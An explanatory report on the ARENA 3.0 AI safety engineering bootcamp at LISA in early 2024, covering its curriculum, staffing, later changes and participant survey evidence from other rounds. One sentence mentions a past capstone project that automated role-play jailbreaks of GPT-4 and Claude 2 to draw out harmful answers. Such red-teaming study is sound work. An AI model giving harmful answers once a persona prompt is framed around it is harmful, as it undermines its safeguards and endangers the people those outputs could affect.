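# The ARENA 3.0 bootcamp at LISA in early 2024 and the evidence on its impact

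## What ARENA 3.0 was and what was published about it

ARENA 3.0 was the third round of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a machine learning engineering bootcamp. ARENA is for people who want to do technical work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The third round ran for four weeks in early 2024 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and had 11 participants. The organisers published impact reports on the second round and on every round from the fourth to the eighth. No published report on the third has been found. Most of the public information about it comes from the call for applicants, the course material and a few lines in the report on the fourth round.

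### The programme, its host and its reports

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He has also worked at the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) wrote in the call for applicants to the third round, *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, that the programme aimed to prepare people for full-time careers as AI safety research engineers, either at leading organisations or independently.

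LISA is a research centre with a shared office for individual researchers and small organisations. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run it, opened it in September 2023, about four months before the third round. Its early residents included Apollo Research and Leap Labs, both AI safety organisations, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on the subject. McDougall and O'Rourke expected participants to benefit from sitting among working researchers, because they could discuss ideas with them and see what the jobs were like. ARENA and LISA also shared people. McDougall sat on LISA's advisory board, and James Fox of the LISA team was ARENA's director by the fourth round, so the praise for the venue in ARENA's reports is not fully independent.

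An impact report is the organisers' own evaluation of one round, based mainly on surveys of the participants. For the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, Li, Hindmarch and Fox (2024) surveyed the fourth round on its first and last days. They collected numerical ratings, multiple-choice answers and free text, and counted how many people raised each theme in the free text. They judged the round against four aims: finding strong participants, teaching them, bringing them into the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall had used three aims, including "improving inside views", meaning participants' own reasoned opinions about the problem.

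### The plan of November 2023

McDougall and O'Rourke posted the call on 7 November 2023 and set the dates as 8 January to 2 February 2024, which makes four working weeks. People who already knew the basics could skip the first. (One answer in the same post asks applicants to be free from 1 January, or from 8 January if they skip a week. That does not fit the advertised dates and is probably a slip.)

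The organisers expected 10 to 15 people in London. They asked applicants for roughly a year of university-level applied mathematics, strong programming skills, some experience of Python and a concern for AI safety, but described these as guidelines and encouraged candidates who were unsure to apply anyway. Selection consisted of a form designed to take about 20 minutes, then a coding assessment and an online interview. The deadline was 27 November, and offers went out on a rolling basis before then.

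ARENA would pay no stipend. It offered each participant £500 towards travel, £1,000 towards housing and up to £500 for a visa, and it covered meals and office space.

Successful applicants would get one or two days of preparatory reading and exercises. The bootcamp was to run on weekdays from nine to five, with most of the early days spent on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. The exercises were tightly structured at first. Later, participants would choose among topics, and in the last week they would work on something of their own choosing, with a teaching assistant (TA) available to help.

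### What the four weeks were meant to teach

The optional first week covered the fundamentals of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, an engineer measures its error on some examples, works backwards through the chain to find how much each weight contributed to that error (backpropagation), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error (optimisation). In the online repository for the third round, ARENA describes exercises in which participants write their own backpropagation code, build the convolution functions used in image recognition, adapt an existing network to a classification task, and build two types of image generator.

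The second week covered transformers and interpretability. A transformer is the type of neural network behind systems such as GPT. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the preceding text. Participants would build one from scratch, generate text with it, and then study mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computations a neural network uses to produce its outputs. In an early exercise, they search a small two-layer model for "induction heads", components that detect a repeated sequence and predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again.

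Only the first two sets of exercises in that chapter were compulsory. Participants could then choose from six others, in any order. One covers indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", and the task is to find the set of components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that does this. Another covers superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, and the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate those features. A third covers function vectors and steering, where adding a particular set of numbers to a model's internal state changes how it behaves. ARENA recommended indirect object identification to experimentalists, superposition to theorists, and function vectors to engineers.

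The third week was on reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The exercises begin with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against sticking with the best so far. Participants then use two standard algorithms on CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One, the deep Q-network, learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action. The other, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, in steps small enough to keep training stable. The chapter ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from human preferences between a language model's answers.

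The plan for the final week was for each participant to choose a published paper related to the course, replicate its results and perhaps extend them. McDougall and O'Rourke strongly encouraged this but were willing to support a well-defined project instead.

*How ARENA course material gets made*, which McDougall posted in July 2024, describes how he wrote the exercises on indirect object identification, superposition and function vectors. He started from existing code or a paper, reproduced the main results (usually over one intense weekend), and then turned his working notebook into exercises, adding hints at many of the points where he had got stuck. He credited much of the first chapter to MLAB, an earlier machine learning bootcamp, several parts of the transformers chapter to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and many sections on reinforcement learning to David Quarel. At least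 one set of exercises was new for the third round, and McDougall released it before the bootcamp began, as *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab*, so that people outside ARENA could use it too.

The repository also holds a chapter on LLM evaluations, which test what large language models can do and how they tend to behave. ARENA wrote that chapter for the fourth round, so it was not part of the third.

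### What is known to have happened

Li and colleagues provide most of the confirmation in a short list of differences between the third and fourth rounds. They report that the third round took place in the first quarter of 2024, lasted four weeks and had 11 participants, near the bottom of the range the organisers had expected. McDougall was a TA throughout, whereas the fourth round's TAs rotated. They also list LISA's bigger office as a change, which implies that the third round used a smaller one there. McDougall commented on the final draft of the report, so someone who had taught the third round saw these statements before publication. The statements are good evidence for the basic facts, but they don't describe how the teaching went or establish whether anyone taught alongside McDougall, although the call had invited applications from TAs for individual chapters and from people who could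 help with the computing setup.

It is harder to establish what the virtual programme involved. McDougall and O'Rourke planned a full-time programme for 20 to 40 people, more than they expected in London, on the platform BlueDot used for its own courses. Each day would usually start with a lecture of 15 to 60 minutes, and participants would then do the same exercises as in London at a gentler pace. They would hand in their work at the end of the day and could ask for feedback. The organisers would help them find partners for pair programming. They would also reimburse subscriptions to Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, in place of the computing power they provided in London.

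There is no known account of the virtual programme running, and no published attendance figure. The later comparison is between 11 participants in ARENA 3.0 and 33 in the fourth round, all of whom attended in person, so the 11 are almost certainly the London group alone. ARENA's repository links to a guide for virtual study, but the guide would suit people working alone just as well as an organised cohort. The virtual programme may have gone ahead as planned, run informally on a smaller scale, or never started.

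The paper replications are similarly uncertain. The fourth round ended with capstone projects, which were short research projects of the participants' own, but Li and colleagues did not list a switch from replications to projects among their main changes. They may have thought it too minor to list, or some of the 11 may have done projects already, as the call allowed. No replication or project from the third round has surfaced to settle the question, nor has a first-hand account by a participant. The course material shows only what participants could have worked through in January 2024, not what they finished.

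### The publication record

O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the second round was out by the time they advertised the third. Li and colleagues published the report on the fourth round on 27 November 2024, less than eight weeks after that round ended. ARENA has since published reports on the fifth, sixth, seventh and, most recently, eighth rounds.

| Round | When it ran | Published impact report |
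|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2023 | O'Rourke and McDougall |
| 3.0 | First quarter of 2024 | None found |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | Li and colleagues |
| 5.0 | 2025 | ARENA |
| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | ARENA |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | ARENA |
| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | ARENA |

Each report from the fifth round on opens with a link to the previous report. The fourth round's report opens with a job advertisement and has no reference to an earlier evaluation.

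McDougall published five posts on LessWrong, the discussion site where the impact reports appear, between the calls for the third and fourth rounds, and none is an impact report. They are a set of exercises, an interpretability puzzle, the announcement of a software tool, a short piece on the features that sparse autoencoders find, and the essay on writing course material, which contains no results from the bootcamp. McDougall has also posted no impact report on the Effective Altruism Forum since April 2024.

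A report on the third round could exist without appearing in these lists. The fourth round's report is also missing from McDougall's LessWrong list, because other people posted it, and O'Rourke or another organiser could have posted one for the third. The organisers may also have written something for private use, for instance for a funder such as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has supported ARENA. Nobody involved has publicly explained the gap, but staffing is a possible reason. A new team took over for the fourth round, and the people who had run the third may have moved on before writing it up.

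In its July 2024 call for applicants to the fourth round, ARENA said the programme had been "successfully run three times". This is the closest thing to a public verdict on the third round, but it is an advertisement and covers all three rounds together. McDougall and O'Rourke had written in 2023 that they would be excited to keep running bootcamps if the third was well received, and the next round had three times as many participants. This suggests that the organisers and their funders were satisfied with the third round. The evidence is weak, however, because the second round had also gone well by the organisers' account and could have justified the expansion without much help from the third. There is no public count of applicants for the 11 places, no description of who got them, and no survey of what they could do before and after the four weeks.

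## What the organisers changed before and after the third round

There is no report on the third round, so the next best evidence of what the organisers learned is the decisions they made before and after it. O'Rourke and McDougall gave reasons for most of the changes they made beforehand, but the new team that took over afterwards explained far fewer of its own.

### Problems in the second round and plans for the third

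The second round lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023. McDougall and O'Rourke had advertised it as taking place at WeWork offices in Moorgate, London, alongside MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. Participants had 24 days of teaching before their capstone projects: five on fundamentals, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning, and four on a chapter called "Training at Scale", about splitting the training of a large model across many processors.

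Participants thought the later chapters were weaker. Their median rating for how well the material was structured, out of ten, was 9 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for Training at Scale. Those who had come to learn about large-scale training or reinforcement learning from human feedback felt they had learned only a little. They would have preferred to build things from first principles instead of using software libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall accepted the criticism and thought the problems arose in large part because users had tested these chapters less than the first two. They planned to have participants write more code from scratch, ask specialists for comments, and move the most important parts of Training at Scale into other chapters.

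In the call for the third round, ARENA dropped Training at Scale as a separate chapter. The survey also gave a reason to keep the chapter and teach it better, since most participants said they could not have learned this material without ARENA, and they said the same of the popular transformers chapter.

O'Rourke and McDougall also thought the course gave too much weight to mechanistic interpretability. They understood the emphasis, since the subject has many open problems, gives researchers quick feedback and doesn't need much computing power. But they suspected it was popular with newcomers partly because programmes like ARENA taught so much of it. They wanted to widen the chapter to other work on model internals, such as steering, and to include other research areas in the final projects or replications. Examples were adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make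 it misbehave, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check.

The chapter that already dominated the course became "much more extensive", but much of the new material was optional, and the organisers had warned that the volume of exercises did not reflect the time they would spend on them. On the published timetables, the chapter took up a third of the teaching days in both rounds (8 of 24, then 5 of 15). Excluding the fundamentals, its share rose from 42% to 50%. Any rebalancing therefore had to come from what participants chose to study during the chapter's week and from the papers they picked at the end.

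Nobody had planned the reading groups properly, so for the next round O'Rourke and McDougall drew up readings for each week and tied them to the exercises. For instance, while participants were implementing reinforcement learning from human feedback, they would discuss reward misspecification, where the reward given to a system fails to match what its designers want.

The organisers also called the second round "quite expensive" and thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. Moving to LISA would reduce the cost per desk. They did not explain why they cut the programme from six weeks to four. Saving money is an obvious explanation, and dropping a four-day chapter would have removed most of a week anyway.

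The switch from capstone projects to paper replications is harder to explain, because the capstones had gone better than the organisers expected. One group automated a method of getting GPT-4 and Claude 2 to produce harmful answers by having them play a character, and several participants continued their projects long after the round ended. O'Rourke and McDougall said they wanted to judge projects more consistently, on criteria such as understanding of the subject, originality and reproducibility. A replication is easier to judge in some respects because it can be compared with a published result. That may be why they switched, but they didn't give it as a reason.

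The organisers also wanted better measurement beyond the projects. They relied heavily on participants' own reports of what they had learned, and they intended to find a way to test learning on the open-ended exercises. The changes that ARENA announced for the third round include neither such a test nor the more specific career advice that the organisers had said they wanted to offer. They may have introduced both without announcing them.

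### How McDougall made the new exercises

The interpretability chapter grew, for example in its exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders. In the second round, participants studied superposition through "toy models" from an Anthropic paper, which are networks small enough to inspect completely. McDougall extended these exercises for the third round in a public code repository, *sae-exercises-mats*. The first four of the six parts cover superposition in toy models. In the fifth, participants train sparse autoencoders on those models, and in the sixth they interpret one trained on a real transformer.

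McDougall says he began with the code notebook Anthropic published with its paper. His earliest versions were little more than that notebook with a few lines removed for students to fill in. He moved further from it as he worked out what was worth teaching. For example, Anthropic's code for drawing one of the charts also calculated the "dimensionality" of each feature, roughly how much of a dimension the feature has to itself. A student running the code would never have noticed the calculation, but McDougall thought the concept was valuable, so he made it a separate exercise.

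McDougall spent most of his effort on the autoencoder material on neuron resampling, a technique that restarts parts of the autoencoder that have stopped responding during training. With it, participants can recover every feature of the toy model and watch this happen in an animation. McDougall liked sections to end with a satisfying result like this and tried to have each exercise test one idea. He also favoured active areas of research, and decided against exercises on causal tracing, an influential method for locating where a model stores information, partly because few people were still working on it.

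McDougall decided how to divide and order the exercises by asking himself what he had needed to understand while reproducing the results. This let him turn recent research into teaching material quickly. It also means that a new set of exercises is better evidence of what he found instructive than of what earlier participants had asked for. Participants' feedback mattered more once the material was in use. O'Rourke and McDougall regarded teaching in person as one of the fastest ways to improve exercises that many others were studying online. The third round presumably improved the autoencoder exercises in this way, but there is no public list of corrections that came from its 11 participants.

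### What changed for the fourth round

ARENA said in its call for the fourth round that the structure would be "broadly the same" as in the third, with an extra week on LLM evaluations. Several other things also changed, and the organisers did not list all of them.

| | Third round | Fourth round | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 33 | None found |
| Length | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | The added week on evaluations |
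| Staff | McDougall as TA throughout | New team, rotating TAs | None found |
| LLM evaluations | Not in the plan | One week | Importance of the field, lack of good teaching material |
| Final week | Paper replications planned | Capstone projects | None found |
| Travel and housing | Fixed contributions | All reasonable travel costs, and accommodation | None found |
| Virtual programme | Planned | Not advertised | None found |
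| Office | LISA's earlier office | LISA's bigger office | Growing needs of LISA's residents |

ARENA gave its fullest explanation for the evaluations week. When a reader asked about it under the call, ARENA replied that the field was growing fast and that both AI companies and governance organisations were hiring for it, so people with the right skills could contribute soon. ARENA also said that the many "minefields for producing false or misleading results" were an especially important reason to have a good curriculum. A badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe, so an evaluator who doesn't know the pitfalls may do harm. In ARENA's report on the round, Chloe Li and her co-authors added that they knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evaluations. Li led the round and helped design the curriculum.

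The final week is less clear than the table makes it look. In its call for applicants, ARENA described a one-week capstone project in the course outline but, further down, repeated word for word the previous year's answer that participants would choose a paper and replicate it. The same answer was still in the 2026 call for the ninth round. The organisers evidently reused old text, so a call for applicants is weak evidence of what participants did in the last week. The evidence is better for the fourth round, because ARENA reported on the finished capstones.

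### Lessons, money, staff or the field

The evaluations week shows that not every difference between the third and fourth rounds was a lesson from the third. O'Rourke and McDougall had named evaluations as a promising topic in September 2023, before they advertised the third round. They left it out because they wanted to work more with experts first and worried that good teaching material might also help people to make AI more capable. By July 2024, there was more demand for evaluators and more willingness to write the course. Neither the call nor the report on the fourth round mentions a request from the third round's participants, or the earlier worry about capabilities.

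Funding probably explains much of the growth in numbers. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a new grant to ARENA following an earlier one in November 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) dates the new grant to July 2024, the same month as the call for the fourth round. At that point ARENA expected 20 to 25 participants. It later selected 33 from about 350 applicants, and Open Philanthropy updated the size of the grant in August. The extra places and the updated grant may be connected, but neither organisation has said so. More money would also explain why ARENA began to pay for accommodation in full, though it may have done so because participants in the third round complained that £1,000 was too little for London.

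McDougall's job at Anthropic probably explains the change of TAs. Algoverse, an AI research programme, describes him as working full-time at the company's London office from 2024. He could hardly have taught every day for five weeks while doing that job, so the rotation need not mean that anyone thought having a single TA had worked badly. The move to a bigger office wasn't ARENA's decision alone. LISA was already planning to move, partly to keep up with the needs of the organisations and researchers it housed.

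The return of capstones is perhaps the change most likely to reflect a lesson from the third round. The organisers had tried projects, planned replications instead, and then gone back to projects. If the replications had been a clear success, they would have had less reason to switch back. But the new team may have preferred projects, or remembered how well they had gone in the second round. The team also kept some of the replication work as preparation, and suggested that participants might apply a method from a paper they had studied to a new problem.

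The course has kept changing for reasons that have little to do with any one group of participants. ARENA used to advise people to complete the exercises without an AI coding assistant. *New ARENA material*, a post from early 2026, leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the exercises faster, because so much had changed since the first versions.

The organisers kept almost exactly the same application timeline for the fourth round. Applications for the third round had opened two months before it began and closed six weeks before. Several fourth-round participants told ARENA that they had too little notice to arrange five weeks off work, and the organisers concluded that ARENA had probably lost strong applicants. Perhaps nobody had complained about the timeline in the third round, when the programme was shorter and offers went out on a rolling basis,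 or perhaps somebody had and the complaint never reached the new team.

### From the fourth round to the fifth

ARENA lengthened its notice period after publishing that it was a problem. In the fourth round, it finished interviewing on 7 August for a programme that began on 2 September. For the fifth, which began on 28 April 2025, it opened applications on 30 January, finished interviewing by 13 March and gave successful applicants a month and a half's notice. Five of the 33 people selected for the fifth round still couldn't attend because of problems with visas and availability.

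Some participants in the fourth round had housing with maintenance problems or long journeys to the office, and a few felt that this affected their learning. The organisers promised a bigger housing budget and earlier bookings. ARENA reported that it had made both changes and had also inspected every property in person. It cited an average daily attendance of 96% as evidence that the changes had worked, but it published no attendance figure for the fourth round, so readers cannot tell whether attendance improved.

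Staff continuity must have helped, since James Hindmarch worked on the fourth round's curriculum and co-wrote its report before leading the fifth round. The evaluations week remained a problem, though. Fourth-round participants had complained of bugs in the code, and ARENA planned to fix these, reorder the material and make it more demanding. After the fifth round, ARENA still listed evaluations as a section to improve, because participants felt it was the one they could most easily have managed alone.

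ARENA explained that participants in the fourth round had found the end of the programme rather abrupt, so during the fifth round's capstone week it offered three careers talks and one-to-one conversations with former participants who now worked in the field. The fourth round's own report does not include this complaint in its list of improvements. The closest item is a promise of more help for people who wanted to continue their projects. After the second round, two years before the fifth, O'Rourke and McDougall had already wanted to give more specific career advice.

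## What participant surveys show about learning

There are no known survey results for ARENA 3.0, and it isn't clear whether the organisers surveyed its 11 participants. Participants in other ARENA rounds with published reports took a similar course, and most thought they had learned a lot, but none of those reports includes a test of what they could do.

### The second and fourth rounds

O'Rourke and McDougall surveyed participants in the second round once, at the end. They didn't state how many people replied, but most of the career questions received 16 answers. Fourteen people strongly agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and the other two agreed. Their answers varied more on whether the course had filled the specific gaps in knowledge that were holding back their plans to become researchers. Eight strongly agreed, four agreed, three were neutral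 and one disagreed.

Participants also rated each chapter from 1 to 10, mostly on the quality of the material. For example, the median rating for intellectual challenge was 9 for the transformers and interpretability chapter and 7 for both reinforcement learning and Training at Scale. The rating that came closest to measuring learning was their agreement, at 8 out of 10, that they could not have learned transformers or Training at Scale without ARENA. It is unclear how literally to take this, because the exercises were free online and more than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying them remotely.

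In the fourth round, ARENA surveyed its 33 participants on the first and last days but asked about technical skills only on the last. Participants rated their confidence in doing three interpretability tasks and four reinforcement learning tasks, each out of 7. The averages were 5.64 for interpretability and 5.44 for reinforcement learning. Without starting scores, these ratings show how able participants felt when they left, but not how much they had learned. Participants already had some of that ability when they arrived, and ten of the 33 had more than four years' experience as software engineers.

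Only 12 people answered ARENA's separate feedback form on the new evaluations week. They gave the week 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. Nearly two thirds of the group didn't reply, and they might have rated it higher or lower.

### Before-and-after ratings since 2025

For the fifth round, ARENA wrote its pre-course and post-course surveys to cover the same subjects so that it could compare the answers. Participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). ARENA has kept this design since.

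| Round | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | LLM evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| 6.0 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
| 7.0 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| 8.0 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

Average survey scores rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points for interpretability and by 2.6 to 3.2 points for reinforcement learning across four groups totalling 110 participants. Scores for the fundamentals of neural networks rose less (1.2 to 2.5 points) because participants arrived knowing more. The third round's curriculum included all three subjects.

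ARENA also asked about particular tasks, and confidence in these usually rose further than the general ratings. In the fifth round, participants' general rating for interpretability reached only 6.1, but their confidence in finding a circuit, the set of components in a model responsible for some behaviour, rose from 4.0 to 8.0. In the eighth round, confidence rose from 3.3 to 7.9 for building a deep Q-network agent, and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent that uses proximal policy optimisation. This is to be expected, since participants spend days on exactly these tasks, whereas after a week of interpretability they can see how much of the subject they haven't touched. The fourth round's scores out of 7 also came from questions about tasks, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the general ratings of about 6. They convert to roughly 8 out of 10, in line with the later task scores.

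The evaluations week had the highest final rating of the three specialist subjects in each of these rounds. It was also the week that participants thought they could most easily have managed alone, apart from a tie with fundamentals in the seventh round. The same was true of the fourth round, where confidence in designing evaluations averaged 6.0 out of 7. A high final rating may therefore mean that a subject is easy to feel competent in, and is weak evidence of how much the teaching added. The third round had no evaluations week, so its participants did not study the subject in which ARENA's gains are most striking.

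The starting scores are also hard to interpret. The seventh round's participants rated themselves higher than earlier groups in reinforcement learning and evaluations, both before and after the programme, and ARENA thought this fitted its impression of a "particularly high-powered" group. The eighth round's participants gave themselves lower starting scores, although they were the most academically senior group so far and the most competitively selected. ARENA suggested that this was because the many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially conscious of what they didn't know, not because the group was weaker. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that higher scores in other rounds could reflect greater confidence rather than greater skill.

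Some of the published figures also contain errors. In one passage on the sixth round, ARENA repeated the fifth round's starting scores for all three subjects, and in its next report it gave the sixth round's enjoyment score as 8.7 instead of 8.9. For the eighth round, it gave the final interpretability score as 6.4 in the summary and 6.3 in the main text. These errors don't change the overall findings, but a difference of a few tenths between rounds doesn't mean much.

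### Satisfaction

Participants have enjoyed every round for which ARENA published a score. These are their average ratings out of 10:

| Round | Overall enjoyment | Exercises | Teaching | Achieved own goals | Value of being at LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.3 | Not reported | 8.9 |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 6.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
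| 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Enjoyment and self-rated learning are only loosely related. The eighth round had the lowest enjoyment score of the five, yet its participants reported about the same gain in interpretability as those in the fifth round, and a larger gain than those in the sixth. The scores for LISA are so close to the maximum that they are of little use for comparing rounds. In the seventh round, 26 of 29 people gave LISA a 10 and the other three gave it a 9.

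The written answers, in which ARENA asks participants to name the most valuable thing they gained, are more informative. In the fourth round, the most common answer was meeting talented and like-minded people. In the fifth, it was skills and knowledge, which 13 of 23 respondents mentioned. In the sixth, it was personal connections, which 14 of 26 mentioned, compared with 11 for skills. In the eighth, 12 of 26 respondents mentioned connections and 18 mentioned skills. Those 18 were 69% of respondents, but ARENA reported 46% for skills because it had switched to calculating each theme's share of all the themes mentioned.

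Around ten of the 26 participants in the eighth round also criticised the morning lectures, most often for feeling rushed, and some people got through only about half of the interpretability material. Average scores do not show problems like these. A group of 11 with one TA throughout might have had more time for questions or less help available, and a high enjoyment score from another round does not show which.

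### How long the material would have taken alone

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's material by themselves, to try to estimate what would have happened without the programme. In the fourth round, participants chose from a list of durations, assuming they would still have ARENA's exercises but no TAs, lectures or programming partner.

Their average estimates were 2.3 weeks for fundamentals, 3.7 for interpretability and 3.2 for reinforcement learning, or 9.2 weeks in total. These subjects resemble the three taught weeks of ARENA 3.0. By these estimates, a person who took all three would have learned in three weeks what would otherwise have taken about nine.

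The later rounds give similar totals for the same subjects:

| Round | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Total (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 7.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

These totals leave out the evaluations week. With it included, the estimates were 9.3 weeks for the fifth round, 10.8 for the sixth, 9.4 for the seventh and 9.6 for the eighth. For the fourth round, ARENA gave a total of 10.2 weeks, although its weekly figures add up to 10.8. This may be because only 25 of the 33 took the optional fundamentals week. Counting the other eight as zero for that week gives an average total of 10.2, and would lower the figure of 9.2 weeks for the three subjects to about 8.6.

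These totals are extrapolated to ARENA 3.0 from participants in later rounds, who had different TAs and worked in groups more than twice the size. The material was also changing, and nobody has published how many of the 11 skipped the first week in January 2024. A smaller group with McDougall teaching every day may have learned faster than later groups, but it is just as possible that the exercises were rougher then and the gain was smaller. Because the later estimates are consistent, it is plausible that ARENA 3.0 saved people several weeks of study, but the evidence doesn't support a specific number.

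Participants were guessing how long the material would have taken them to learn alone, since they had not tried, and ARENA's reports don't define how many hours a week of solo study contains. It is also unclear how much material they had in mind. In a comment under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, the former participant and TA who wrote the post recalled there being five or six large sets of exercises for the last three days of interpretability week, and having seen only two. Someone thinking of all the exercises would give a much longer estimate than someone thinking of the ones they had finished.

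The time needed to study the material independently may also change as study tools improve. The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth round to 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI assistants could explain the drop, but the estimate for reinforcement learning did not fall, so the cause may be something about the interpretability week itself.

Many participants would never have finished the material alone. One in the eighth round wrote that ARENA's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", and that speed mattered less. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. Without the bootcamp, people like this would have studied for a few days rather than nine weeks, so an average number of weeks of solo study understates what they gained.

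### How far to trust the ratings

Self-ratings can reasonably show whether people feel more capable, but they are less reliable for showing whether people are more capable, mainly because the course changes how people judge themselves. Someone who has never trained an agent may think a 4 in reinforcement learning is about right, then discover during the course how much there is to know. *Advancing Health Equity Through Equity-Centered Leadership Development with Interprofessional Healthcare Teams*, an evaluation of a leadership course, uses the usual name for this problem, response shift bias, which means that a participant's frame of reference changes between the two surveys, probably because of the training.

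Evaluators can estimate the size of the shift by asking people on the last day to rate their starting level again. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* explains the calculation. Suppose a participant rates herself 4 before a course and 7 after it, then decides in hindsight that she had started at 2. Her ordinary gain is 3 points (7 minus 4), the shift is 2 points (4 minus 2), and her gain measured by a single standard is 5 points (7 minus 2). In that study, the programme's apparent effects grew after the adjustment, though mindfulness training is very different from a machine learning course. *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* points out that people may misremember where they started, and that they tend to assume they must have learned something.

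Some participants in the sixth round told ARENA that its figures might understate their progress for this reason, and ARENA agreed that the problem was hard to solve. From the seventh round, it began asking people at the end how accurate their first self-ratings had been. In that round, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most people thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underrated themselves, and only two said they had overrated themselves. If those answers are correct, the eighth round's gains are more likely to be slightly too large than too small, contrary to what the sixth round's participants suspected. ARENA did not publish revised starting scores, so nobody can calculate the correction.

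Gratitude probably raises the final ratings. Participants fill in the second survey on the last day of an intense month with people they like, after ARENA has paid for their food and housing. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an organiser of ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, acknowledged that self-reports at the end of a programme can mislead and said ARBOx was doing a six-month follow-up.

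The surveys also had no control group, which makes it hard to tell whether participants learned more than they would have from another course or from a month spent on research. This is less of a problem for judging whether they learned anything. People who study reinforcement learning full-time for a week and build working agents will almost certainly know more about it afterwards, and nothing else in those five weeks is likely to explain a rise of three points.

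James Hindmarch, who has led ARENA since the fifth round, defended the surveys in the same discussion. He said that participants rate their ability to do concrete tasks that ARENA considers valuable in research, and that the organisers survey people at the start and end of the course because its effect is otherwise so difficult to measure. The task questions are the best part of the design. "Can you build this agent?" is much clearer than "How good are you at reinforcement learning?", and participants can answer from recent experience, since the exercises include automatic tests that check whether their code works.

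But participants did that work with hints, a partner and a TA nearby, and ARENA advises people who are short of time to skip exercises or look at the solutions. Being able to finish an exercise may not help much with research, where nobody supplies the question or the tests. One former participant commented under the post that solving the course's problems had not significantly improved their research, although they still thought most people in AI safety would be better off doing ARENA than not. This is one person's opinion, but the surveys have no question that could confirm or refute it.

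In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to measure learning by something other than self-reports. Three years later, ARENA still bases its published evaluations mainly on the two surveys. It could run a modest test by asking participants to build a small agent without help on the first and last days, then checking the agents with the automatic tests it already has.

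## Later careers, costs and the question of what ARENA caused

Surveys on the last day of a course come too early to show whether it has helped anyone into AI safety work. The only known evidence about careers that covers the third round is a sentence in ARENA's July 2024 call for applicants. ARENA said that alumni of its first three rounds had gone on to MATS and LASR Labs, which train researchers, and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a group that tests what advanced AI models can do, and that some had started their own AI safety organisations. It gave no numbers and did not say which rounds these people came from. When a reader asked for success stories, ARENA pointed to the paragraph containing that sentence.

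The OpenAI engineer may well have come from the second round, since O'Rourke and McDougall had already reported that OpenAI hired a participant from that round. Third-round participants had finished only five months before the call.

No third-round participant is known to have publicly described what they did next. The closest evidence is an anonymous remark in a survey MATS ran of its former participants in early to mid-2024. The respondent had attended MATS in 2023 but would have preferred to wait until 2024, because they had since gained more machine learning skills through ARENA. They may have been one of the third round's 11 participants, since that was ARENA's most recent round at the time, but they could also have attended the second round or studied the exercises online.

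### Job counts from other rounds

O'Rourke and McDougall evaluated the second round soon after it ended and had few jobs to report. Besides the person at OpenAI, one participant had reached the final interview rounds at DeepMind. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had asked ARENA about promising participants. Many of the group were undergraduates who would not be looking for work for a year or two.

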